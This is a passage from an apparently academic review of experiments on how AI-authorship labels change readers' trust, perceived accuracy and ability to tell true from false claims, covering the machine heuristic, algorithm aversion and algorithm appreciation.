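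Liçenji and Hoxha nevertheless report that most of the results they reviewed showed no difference between AI and human labels. The two findings are compatible, because an experiment with a few hundred participants who each rate one article will most likely miss a small effect. If the true drop is 0.07 standard deviations, as in the first experiment by Longoni and colleagues, and each participant gives one rating, a researcher needs about 6,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Longoni and colleagues detected it with half as many because each person rated at least 30 headlines, which averages out some of the noise.

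Two recent meta-analyses differ on how actual authorship changes the effect of an AI label, but they measured different outcomes. Wang and Huang found that the label lowered people's general evaluation of the news more when a machine had written the articles, and they measured this evaluation separately from credibility. Kim and colleagues found that the label lowered credibility more when humans had written the text.

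Both comparisons are also weak evidence about cause because they compare different studies. Studies that used machine-written articles may also have been older, covered different topics, or used a less capable machine. Altay and Gilardi avoided this problem by randomly varying the real author and the label within one experiment. Compared with the group that saw no labels, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.17 points for headlines written by ChatGPT and by 0.18 points for headlines written by humans. The real author seems to make no difference to the label's effect, at least for short headlines.

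### Readers who miss the label

A label can't affect readers who don't notice it. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, tested how much this matters. In July 2023, 820 Americans read a short article about the weather or the stock market, under the byline of either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Half first had to spend five seconds on a page of instructions that included who wrote the article.

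About 98% of the people who read these instructions could later say whether the author was a human or an algorithm, compared with no more than 53% of those who saw only the byline. People who knew from the start that an algorithm had written the article found it significantly less credible than people who knew that a human had. Among those who saw only the byline, there was practically no difference in credibility.

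Waddell presents the study as mostly a null result, because nine of the eleven ratings he examined did not differ significantly between human and algorithm. One of the nine was accuracy, which averaged 5.13 for the human and 5.03 for the algorithm on a seven-point scale. That gap is about 0.07 standard deviations, the same as in the first experiment by Longoni and colleagues, but Waddell had planned his sample to detect effects of around 0.2. His result therefore doesn't contradict theirs, though it makes a large effect on perceived accuracy unlikely.

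Other researchers have handled inattentive participants in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare. In the first experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 18% of participants misremembered which kind of reporter had written the headlines. The researchers kept these participants in the main analysis and reached the same conclusions when they excluded them. Some experimenters remove anyone who can't name the source, so they estimate the label's effect only on people who read it. Outside the laboratory, the effect of a small byline is probably closer to what Waddell found without the instructions.

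Calling attention to the label, however, may well lead a participant who has just spent five seconds reading that an algorithm wrote the article to conclude that the researcher wants to know what she thinks of algorithms. These experiments also ask people to judge what they read, which ends the truth default. In everyday reading, an unnoticed label will have no effect, but one that makes an otherwise trusting reader stop and think could have a larger effect than these ratings suggest.

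### Doubting the source more than the statement

The size of the penalty also depends on whether researchers ask about the statement or its source. In the first experiment by Longoni and colleagues, participants trusted AI reporters less than human reporters by nearly 0.8 standard deviations, about ten times the gap in their accuracy ratings for the headlines.

A survey that asks people whether they trust AI journalism will make their doubts look much larger than they are when the same people read an actual headline. A participant who rates a headline about vaccines can draw on what she has already read about vaccines, how plausible the claim seems and how it is worded. The label is one more piece of evidence, and often a weak one. When she has to say how much she trusts an AI reporter, she can draw on little except her opinion of AI.

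Longoni and colleagues found that lower trust in AI reporters could statistically account for the lower accuracy ratings. They do not claim that the lower trust caused the lower ratings, since other differences between people could affect both. They also asked about trust only after people had rated every headline.

Credibility ratings are also hard to interpret because researchers measure credibility in different ways. Waddell's main measure averaged ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the article was, and it gave the human author a small but significant advantage. Of the three ratings, only "authentic" differed significantly on its own, at 5.07 for the human and 4.64 for the algorithm. A reader may think an algorithm's weather report is accurate and still find it odd to call it authentic. If a scale includes that word, some of the credibility penalty may have little to do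 with whether people believe the article.

The effect of a label may also depend on the kind of text. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, showed people news articles or social media posts labeled as written by AI or by a human. People found them about equally credible under either label, except that they rated posts slightly higher when the label was human. Perhaps the author matters more to a post's credibility because posts often report personal experience or opinion, while a news article contains more that readers can assess for themselves. But people relied on similar clues to judge AI and human information, and their existing attitudes to AI did not affect their ratings.

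### Who the AI is compared with

The largest penalty comes from an experiment on health advice, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026). In it, 1,502 American adults read conversations in which someone asks a medical question, such as whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The same advice came from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated its credibility at 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT.

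The table shows the drop in each experiment as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible rating.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Drop | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, one label per person | Human reporter | 0.076 on 1–4 | 2.5% |
| Longoni and colleagues, both labels | Human reporter | 0.145 on 1–4 | 4.8% |
| Altay and Gilardi, first study, accuracy | No label | 0.21 on 1–6 | 4.2% |
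| Altay and Gilardi, second study, accuracy, no definition | No label | 0.12 on 1–6 | 2.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | No label | 0.163 on 1–5 | 4.1% |
| Waddell, accuracy | Human reporter | 0.10 on 1–7 | 1.7% |
| Landrum and colleagues, ChatGPT | Registered nurse | 0.32 on 1–5 | 8% |
| Landrum and colleagues, AI nurse | Registered nurse | 0.40 on 1–5 | 10% |

The human source changed along with the topic, so these results don't establish that people distrust AI more when their health is at stake. A reporter or an unnamed author has no particular authority on COVID-19 or basic income, while a registered nurse has training and a license. Some of the gap must reflect respect for nurses, but we can't tell how much because no participants saw the advice attributed to an unqualified human. Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who failed to identify the source, so everyone in their results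 had noticed the label.

The same experiment gives little reason to think that high stakes explain the nurse's advantage. The advantage was not significantly larger for chest discomfort than for a low-risk question about whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol. People also found advice from the AI nurse, which was described as a specialist, no more credible than ChatGPT's.

People again doubted the source more than its advice. The AI nurse scored 0.58 standard deviations below the human nurse for competence. The gap was roughly 0.3 standard deviations for the credibility of the advice, and about 0.2 for whether the person in the story should follow it. Someone may rate an AI as less competent than a human nurse and still agree that a person with chest pain should go to the hospital.

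The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Landrum and colleagues wrote two versions of the advice for both the chest discomfort and the cholesterol questions. One version was what most people would expect, such as cutting down on saturated fat, and the other was accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. People rated the surprising advice 0.34 points less credible, whether it came from the nurse or an AI. Although the AI label made people less inclined to believe the advice, the average rating for both AI sources was still slightly above 3, which stood for "moderately credible".

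Evidence is mixed on whether the topic changes the penalty. Wang and Huang found that machine authorship hurt evaluations of news about social and political issues more than news about the environment. Kim and colleagues expected a larger credibility penalty on topics that involve people's values, but the trend in that direction was not statistically significant. Waddell tested the idea directly by adding a contentious claim to some of his articles, such as that high temperatures were evidence of climate change. The gap between articles attributed to a human and those attributed to an algorithm stayed about the same.

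## Whether labels help people tell true from false

A label that makes readers believe everything a little less will lead them to doubt some true statements as well as some false ones. Lawmakers who require AI labels usually hope the labels will help readers tell the two apart. One aim of the European Union's AI Act is to limit disinformation, and a label that serves this aim should lower belief in false statements more than in true ones. An experiment can test whether a label does this only if it includes both kinds of statement and the researchers record which are true.

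### Three patterns

A reader who rates statements from 1 to 5 might give true ones 3.6 on average and false ones 2.6. An AI label could change her ratings in three ways.

| | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Equal drop | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Larger drop for false statements | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Crossover | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

If a label lowers a reader's belief in true and false statements equally, it has made her more suspicious without changing how well she tells them apart. If it lowers her belief in false statements more than in true ones, she has become better at telling them apart. If it lowers her belief in true statements and raises it in false ones, she has become worse.

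The gap between the average ratings of true and false statements is only a rough guide to how well people tell them apart. If a label makes people avoid 1s and 5s, both averages move toward the middle, which can look like a mild crossover, with true statements rated lower and false ones higher. But a change in people's threshold for calling a statement true can't produce a crossover by itself, because it moves both averages in the same direction.

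In large headline experiments, Longoni and colleagues found roughly the first pattern, and so did Altay and Gilardi. Other experiments can't distinguish the three patterns. In the one by Wang and colleagues, for example, everyone read about the same topic and nobody saw a false version.

### A crossover in Chinese health posts

In an experiment in China in the spring of 2024, labeling health posts as AI-generated had opposite effects on how reliable people found true and false posts. The researchers showed 433 people four true and four false short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Each post was randomly assigned to appear with or without a red notice above the text, warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts were incorrect, and they rated the reliability of each from 1 to 5.

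The researchers had predicted that the notice would make true posts more credible and false posts less credible, but the opposite happened. After adjusting for topic and demographics, the notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71. Without the notice, people rated true posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, they could no longer tell the two apart on average, rating false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

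People's attitudes to AI changed the size of these effects. The notice raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.42 points among people with fairly positive attitudes, and still raised it by 0.69 among people with fairly negative ones. It lowered the credibility of true food posts by 0.19 points in the first group and 0.44 in the second. Disliking AI therefore lowered ratings of labeled food posts, whether true or false, as a stricter threshold for believing them would. For posts about disease, attitudes made no significant difference to how the notice affected false posts.

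The researchers explain this with the machine heuristic, the tendency to think of machines as objective. It may have led some readers to put extra trust in false posts that sounded factual. True posts depended more on explanation, and readers may have wanted a human expert who could answer for it. The researchers add that people in China tend to view AI more favorably than people in the West do.

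This explanation is possible, but the experiment didn't measure whether readers thought of AI as objective or whether the false posts sounded more factual. The researchers also came up with it after the results had contradicted their predictions.

Differences in writing style might also explain this result. The researchers took articles from an official Chinese website that debunks science rumors, and used GPT-4 to turn the articles into true posts and the rumors into false ones. The true posts therefore probably read like corrections, and the false ones like tips or warnings. The notice may have affected these two styles differently, regardless of whether the posts were true.

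The small number of posts is a bigger problem. The experiment's 433 participants each rated eight posts, and the nearly 3,500 ratings make the result very strong statistically. But only four of the posts were false, and more ratings of those four can't show that people would rate other false posts the same way.

The results give some reason to think they wouldn't. Among people with average attitudes to AI, the notice raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.05 points. Since the average rise for all false posts was 0.71, the rise for false disease posts must have been about 0.37. So two posts about food were responsible for most of the effect. The researchers found no significant variation in overall credibility between posts, but they acknowledge that eight posts are too few for this check to reveal much.

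### A similar experiment without the crossover

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (Li and Yang, 2024) is close to a replication. Li and Yang recruited 957 people in April 2024 through Credamo, the same Chinese survey platform that the Weibo experiment used, and excluded 157 who finished too quickly, which left 800. Each participant read one accurate and one inaccurate news item, and one accurate and one inaccurate advertisement, all about health or food. For half of the participants, all four texts had a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI".

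In Li and Yang's study, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of accurate texts by about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale and raised that of inaccurate texts by about 0.01, shrinking the gap between them by less than 0.04. These changes go in the same directions as the crossover, but chance could easily explain them. In the Weibo experiment, the notice shrank the gap between true and false posts by 0.92 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. Li and Yang's sample was large enough that they would very likely have detected a change a quarter that size.

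Participants in the Weibo experiment could compare posts with and without the notice, whereas Li and Yang showed each person only one kind. Longoni and colleagues found a larger effect when people saw both labels, but that effect was a drop for both true and false headlines. Comparison might therefore explain why the Weibo effect was large, but not why false posts gained.

The wording also differed. A notice that software has "detected" AI writing may suggest that the author tried to hide the use of AI, although that would presumably make readers more suspicious.

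Li and Yang's study also has weaknesses. They recruited everyone in the labeled group before starting on the unlabeled group, so the groups might have differed in other ways. They did find one significant sign of a crossover in willingness to share. The label made people about 0.18 points less willing to share accurate texts and 0.10 points more willing to share inaccurate ones. But the evidence for a crossover in belief is still a single result from a handful of posts. An experiment with dozens of true and false posts on varied topics would be a much better test.

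### Labels on images, judgments about claims

Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers instead of ratings, so they could calculate d′ and c directly. In April 2025, they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union the same 24 social media posts, each with a caption and an image. Half of the claims were true. Half of the true claims and half of the false ones had AI-generated images, and the rest had images made by humans.

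One false claim, with an AI image, was that a mob of migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England. A true claim, also with an AI image, was that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

One group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image and on no others. The third group saw the same label, but one in three posts was mislabeled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

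In this experiment, the label described the image rather than the claim, and both photographs and AI-generated images can illustrate true or false claims. Because the researchers had balanced the posts, knowing that an image was AI-generated didn't help participants judge whether the claim was true.

People still used the labels to judge whether claims were true. When a false claim had an AI image, they correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image was labeled and 82.1% if it wasn't. But they also rejected more true claims with AI images when the images were labeled. The groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, most of which had no label. Labeling had no detectable effect on how people judged true claims with human-made images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had considered that labels might make people think harder about all posts, or at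 least the labeled ones. The results fit a simpler habit, in which people take a label as a sign that a claim is false and the lack of one as a sign that it is true.

Average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. If half of the claims are true, this drop means about one fewer correct answer per hundred. The drop was barely statistically significant, so the evidence that labels harm discernment is weak, but the result is fairly good evidence that they didn't improve it much.

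The average threshold, c, was 0.47, which means that people were quite suspicious, perhaps because the instructions had asked them to identify false claims. People who saw labels became more suspicious of claims with AI images and less suspicious of false claims with human-made images. The researchers calculated c over all 24 posts together, so these shifts largely canceled out, and c did not differ significantly between people who saw labels and people who didn't. A separate c for each kind of image would have shown both shifts.

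Participants relied on the labels despite doubting them. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. The labels had no detectable effect on how confident people were in their answers.

If realistic AI images accompany false claims more often than true ones on real platforms, a reader who relies on the label will do better than one who ignores it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true claims with realistic AI images on fact-checking websites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. However, fact-checkers mostly look at suspicious posts, so their archives are a biased sample.

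In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan asked 877 German Instagram users whether the events shown in 12 images had really happened. Six images were authentic photographs, and six were AI-generated or AI-altered images that a news agency's fact-checkers had investigated. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labeled images by 0.27 standard deviations, and seeing labels raised belief in the unlabeled images by about a fifth as much. In this set of images, both changes mostly moved people toward the right answer. People seem to have relied on labels in much the same way as in the earlier experiment, but only here did the label have much to do with whether the content was true.

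### Labels and bad reasoning

People who evaluate AI answers often have to judge arguments that they can inspect for themselves. *Label Over Logic?* comes closest to this situation. In January 2026, 505 Americans each read 32 comments on news stories, and half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. For example, one commenter argued that a fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy and their confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated their trust in the commenter.

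Before starting, four of the five groups read that all the comments came from one kind of source, and the fifth read nothing about the source. Humans had actually written all the comments with help from AI.

| Stated source | Logic of sound comments | Logic of fallacious comments | Gap | Trust in commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
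| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

Ratings of sound comments are nearly the same under the human and AI labels, but fallacious comments score 0.82 points lower under the AI label, so the gap between sound and fallacious comments is three times as large under that label. An experiment that tested only these two labels would therefore appear to show the second pattern, and could suggest that the AI label had made people more discerning.

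Ratings from the group with no label rule this out. That group rated fallacious comments at 2.40, which was not significantly different from the 2.53 under the AI label. People noticed the bad arguments without being told that an AI had written them. Only the human label changed their judgment, by making them much more forgiving of faulty reasoning.

A more lenient threshold probably doesn't explain this, because it should have raised ratings of sound comments too. Those ratings stayed about the same, even though they averaged less than 4 out of 5 and had room to rise. Discernment therefore probably fell, although mean ratings can't confirm this. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check by calculating the area under the curve from the individual ratings.

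People may have read less carefully when they thought a human was mainly responsible. The two groups with a human as the main author took about 25 minutes on average, compared with about 28 for the others, a difference of roughly six seconds per comment. They were no less confident, though, as average confidence in judging fallacious comments was between 3.79 and 3.90 in all five groups. People who judge a bad argument leniently because of its label may therefore feel no less sure of their verdict.

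Word order in the mixed labels also mattered. Participants understood "human with AI assistance" as a person's ideas polished by an AI, and "AI with human assistance" as an AI's ideas refined by a person. They treated the first almost like purely human work and the second almost like purely AI work. A reviewer who hears that a colleague wrote a report "with AI assistance" may therefore examine its reasoning less closely than if she had heard nothing about its author.

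Labels affected discernment much more here than in the study by Longoni and colleagues, which found almost equal drops for true and false headlines. This may be because people can spot a bad argument by reading carefully, but can't tell that way whether a vaccine trial had the result a headline reports. If labels change how carefully people read, they should matter more for judging arguments than for judging isolated facts. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same people both tasks.

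This effect may be unusually large. Compared with no label, the human label raised ratings of fallacious comments by 0.95 points, or 24% of the scale's range, while AI labels in the news experiments changed ratings by less than 5%. Half the comments contained fallacies, and participants had just read an introduction to faulty arguments. People who aren't looking for fallacies might miss more of them under any label, which would leave less room for a human label to make their judgments worse.

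### What a label can tell an evaluator about one item

An AI label is evidence about whether a statement is true only if false statements are labeled at a different rate from true ones. Consider a feed of 1,000 posts, of which 300 are false. If 60% of the false posts and 20% of the true posts have an AI label, then 180 false posts and 140 true posts are labeled. About 56% of the labeled posts are false, compared with 18% of the unlabeled ones. A reader who is more suspicious of the labeled posts will therefore judge the feed more accurately than if she ignored the label. If she rejects every labeled post, however, she will be wrong about all 140 true ones.

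If instead 40% of the false posts and 40% of the true ones were labeled, 30% of the posts would be false among both the labeled and the unlabeled. The label would be no evidence of whether a post was true, as with the claims that Höltervennhoff and colleagues used. A reader who believed labeled posts less would gain nothing overall, and if she also trusted unlabeled posts more, she would believe more of the 180 false ones among them.

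All of a chatbot's answers come from an AI, so an AI label can't help an evaluator tell which ones are true. If she knows that the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, she can use that rate to decide how readily to accept its answers, but until she looks at what they say, each is equally likely to be wrong. To find the errors, she needs to check details that differ between answers, such as a date she can look up or a step in the argument that doesn't follow.

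## The machine heuristic, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

When an AI label changes how much readers believe a statement, it does so mostly because of what they already think of AI. Communication researchers explain this with the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that relies on stereotypes about machines. Psychologists who study advice have found both algorithm aversion and its opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight because they think an algorithm produced it.

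Much of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because the experiments differ in which human they compare the machine with and in whether participants have seen the machine make mistakes.

### How a machine cue affects credibility

The machine heuristic comes from the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) argues that people online have too much to read and often can't tell where it came from, so they judge credibility from surface cues. The model is named after four features of digital media that supply these cues: modality (such as text or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. The machine heuristic belongs under agency.

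When an algorithm picks the news on a website, a page that names no editor can bring to mind a rule of thumb, perhaps that machines have no politics. This rule implies that the selection is fair, so the stories seem better and more credible. The reader may not notice that she has used a rule. Sundar writes that people in this position can seldom give a reason and simply say that the message feels credible.

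The machine heuristic affects a reader's judgment only if she notices the cue when she makes that judgment, the rule comes to mind easily, and it seems relevant. A label can't trigger the rule in people who don't read it, and many of Waddell's participants missed his algorithm byline. A reader who thinks machines are good at arithmetic may not apply that belief to an AI's advice about her marriage.

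Sundar's main evidence is an experiment he ran with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical news stories online, but some thought news editors had selected them, while others thought the computer, other users or they themselves had. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. They liked the stories best when other users had supposedly chosen them. Sundar attributes this to a different shortcut, the assumption that a popular story must be good.

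This result supports the machine heuristic only indirectly, as the explanation Sundar considers probable. The computer also only selected the stories. A machine can select stories without favoring a party even if it cannot tell whether they are true, so trust in its selection need not extend to statements it writes.

If a reader applies the favorable stereotype to an AI's statements, her suspicion threshold (c) will fall. The stereotype can't help her tell the AI's true statements from its false ones, and it could lower her discernment (d′) if she relies on it instead of reading closely. But Sundar notes that people can use a heuristic deliberately while analyzing a message, so using one doesn't always mean reading carelessly.

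Chatbots complicate the model because they are machines that talk like people, so they offer cues for both the machine heuristic and the social presence heuristic. Sundar describes the latter as a rival shortcut in which people respond to a computer as if it were a social being. He suggests that the machine heuristic makes a source more credible when the task is to select news objectively, and that social presence does so when the content is emotional.

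### Objective, but lacking judgment

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire to measure how strongly someone believes in the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines perform better than people. They drew items from a formal definition and an open-ended survey of 270 people, then gave the items to 448 others to see which ones correlated. A third survey of 411 more people confirmed the structure of the final seven-item scale.

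Yang and Sundar also identified six groups of words that describe machines: expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. They treat these as parts that make up the belief, whereas the seven items are signs that someone holds it. Someone could think machines are efficient but not fair, and each opinion would contribute separately to what she expects of a machine.

"Rigid" and "superfluous" are negative descriptions, and other researchers pair the positive form of the heuristic, the belief that algorithms are objective and precise, with a negative form, the belief that they lack human judgment. Liao and colleagues tested what happens when a person holds both beliefs.

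In one study, 291 American adults used a simulated social media feed in which a fact-checker, either human or AI, had marked posts as false. The posts carried six headlines that varied in credibility. Some participants got no explanation for the verdict. For others, the fact-checker pointed to suspicious wording or cited information that contradicted the post.

Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that participants trusted the AI and human fact-checkers about equally. Those who thought of the AI as objective and precise trusted it more, and those who thought it lacked human judgment trusted it less. The researchers concluded that the two beliefs offset each other. For example, if thinking about the AI's precision raises trust by 0.3 points and thinking about its lack of judgment lowers it by 0.3, the average will be the same as for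 a human, even though the label has affected everyone.

The negative belief was more common when the fact-checker cited contradicting evidence, which people think requires judgment. People had more faith in AI to spot telltale wording. Sundar, who worked on the study, thinks people who hold this stereotype underestimate AI, which he believes can sift evidence from many sources very efficiently.

Liao argues that label experiments may get such different results because people hold two beliefs with opposite effects on trust, one positive and one negative. But this explanation can fit any result after the fact, since a researcher can attribute a rise in trust to the positive belief, a fall to the negative one, and no change to the two canceling out. Liao and colleagues guarded against this by registering their plan in advance and measuring both beliefs. Even so, equal average trust is weak evidence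 that the beliefs canceled exactly, because with about 145 people per source, the experiment would usually have missed a difference much smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

### Compared with a journalist or a scientist

If the machine heuristic works as Sundar describes, people who believe in it should give extra credit to machines but not to humans. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, tested this by showing 233 people a short tweet in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The tweet made either an accurate or an inaccurate factual claim. Participants rated the source's credibility, objectivity and bias, and how accurate the information seemed.

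Jung and colleagues found no significant overall difference between ratings of a journalist and ratings of a bot. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic gave higher ratings for credibility, objectivity and accuracy, and saw less bias. This pattern held across the whole sample, which included people who had seen a journalist. Ratings of the journalist and the bot differed only among people who scored high on the heuristic, and this result came from an unplanned analysis.

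The proposed "evanishing effect" is that people notice whether a source is human or AI but no longer consistently favor either. The effect may be real, but an experiment of this size would probably miss any gap below about 0.37 standard deviations, which is five times the drop Longoni and colleagues found in their first headline experiment. The link between the machine heuristic and credibility could also arise because some people agree with most questionnaire items and rate most things highly. They would score high on both measures without using the heuristic.

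People can rate AI as less biased than humans. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people read political news by a human or an AI journalist. They trusted the human journalist more but thought the AI journalist was less biased. These ratings are consistent because bias is only one reason a reporter might get a story wrong, and a reader who thinks an AI has no political loyalties may still doubt that it understood the story. If the experiment had measured only perceived bias, it would have seemed that people preferred the AI journalist.

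How people judge an AI also depends on their opinion of humans. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a study of who should moderate online content, reports that users who distrust other people tend to think better of machines. An AI can seem objective compared with a journalist whom the reader suspects of taking sides, but it may have no such advantage over a human whose job is to be objective.

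Two German experiments on sunscreen support this. Participants imagined that a friend wanted to know whether sunscreens with nanoparticles were safe, then read a factually correct conversation about it. In the second experiment, in February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a human scientist. The researchers predicted that people would find the chatbot more objective than the scientist, and therefore more trustworthy.

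People instead found the scientist more objective. On seven-point scales, they rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11, and the credibility of the scientist's information at 5.38 and the chatbot's at 4.96. Once again, the gap was larger for the source than for the information. The credibility gap is 7% of the scale, which is close to the gap between a nurse and an AI in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues and larger than the gaps in experiments on news.

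Perceived objectivity statistically accounted for the whole credibility gap, but this may not show that objectivity caused the gap. Ratings of objectivity and credibility were so closely related, with a standardized coefficient of 0.86, that participants may barely have distinguished them. Someone with a good impression of the scientist would probably have rated him highly on both.

The experiment also tested whether a chatbot loses its machine-like objectivity when it seems more human. Half of the participants saw the conversation appear gradually, with typing indicators, and half saw it all at once under headings. The gradual conversation seemed *more* objective, whichever source it came from, and the effect was about as large as that of the source. The researchers suggest that a quick reply leaves less time to invent something misleading.

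The first sunscreen experiment, with 508 people in October 2023, used only the chatbot. Half of them read a disclaimer that its data sources were unknown and might be poor, which should have weakened any assumption that a machine must be objective. The disclaimer had no significant effect on ratings of trustworthiness or credibility. It lowered perceived objectivity by only about 0.2 standard deviations, less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half of the participants failed the question that checked whether they had taken in the disclaimer, but excluding them didn't change the result. Participants' general attitude to chatbots predicted their ratings of this one far better than the disclaimer did.

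### Algorithm aversion after seeing mistakes

In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, people form an opinion of a machine by watching it work. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as a business school admissions officer. Participants used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real past students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data.

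Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers. Another saw how the model did on 15 students, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

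Participants would have earned more on average by betting on the model's forecasts ($1.78) than on their own ($1.38). But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform them. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

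The task in other studies was to predict how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The model's lead was much larger on this task, with people off by about eight ranks and the model by about four. In the fourth study, 354 people chose between the model and another participant, so they had no forecasts of their own to defend. The effect appeared in all of these studies. The table shows average confidence in each forecaster, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("a lot"), among people who had seen no forecasts and among people who had seen only that forecaster's.

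| Study | Model, not seen | Model, seen | Human, not seen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students, own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| 3a: airlines, own forecasts | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| 3b: airlines, own forecasts | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| 4: students, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Dietvorst and colleagues combined all four groups in each study and found that seeing the model's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the model in every study. Seeing the human's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, even though the human made larger mistakes in every study. They conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

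Study 4 is the closest comparison to belief in other people's statements, and the asymmetry is weaker there. Confidence in the model fell by 0.44 points, and confidence in the other person fell by 0.32. People in the other studies may have been patient partly because they were judging themselves.

The table also shows that people who had seen nothing were more confident in the model than in the human in all four studies. They began with something like the positive machine heuristic, which the instructions had encouraged by describing the model as sophisticated. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it to roughly the level of confidence in the human. A participant who expects a model to be nearly perfect learns a lot when it misses by 23 percentiles on average, but she already knew that people are bad at this. Losing more confidence in the model is therefore not irrational in itself.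 The mistake was then choosing the human, which most people did even when they were equally confident in both.

### Algorithm appreciation for identical advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that researchers often cite Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, although Dietvorst's participants who had seen no forecasts mostly chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues' experiments keep the advice the same and change only its label.

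In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his real weight. Half read that this was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment. The rest read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm was an average.

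Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average weight was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human label.

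The same preference appeared when people forecast how songs would rank in the charts and how attractive one person would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked 199 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers predicted the opposite of the actual result.

However, the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the choice Dietvorst and colleagues usually offered. It also weakened among experts. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

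The human advisers in these experiments were past participants with no special knowledge, sometimes a crowd and sometimes a single person. A reader who sees "another participant" may picture someone who is guessing as much as she is, whereas "an algorithm" suggests a tool built for the task. Landrum and colleagues compared an AI with a registered nurse, and the sunscreen experiment compared an AI with a professor. With such different human sources, the results would probably differ too.

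### When people prefer the machine

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and that otherwise they prefer the human.

To test this, coders rated how capable AI seems in each situation and how much the situation calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations where it seemed capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, and preferred humans by 0.50 everywhere else. *Why our minds sometimes say no* (MIT Sloan, 2025) gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples where people tend to favor AI. Its opposite example is skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI because they feel that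 their own case needs individual attention.

In a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues split situations at the median rating for each condition. The table gives the average preference in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean a preference for AI.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
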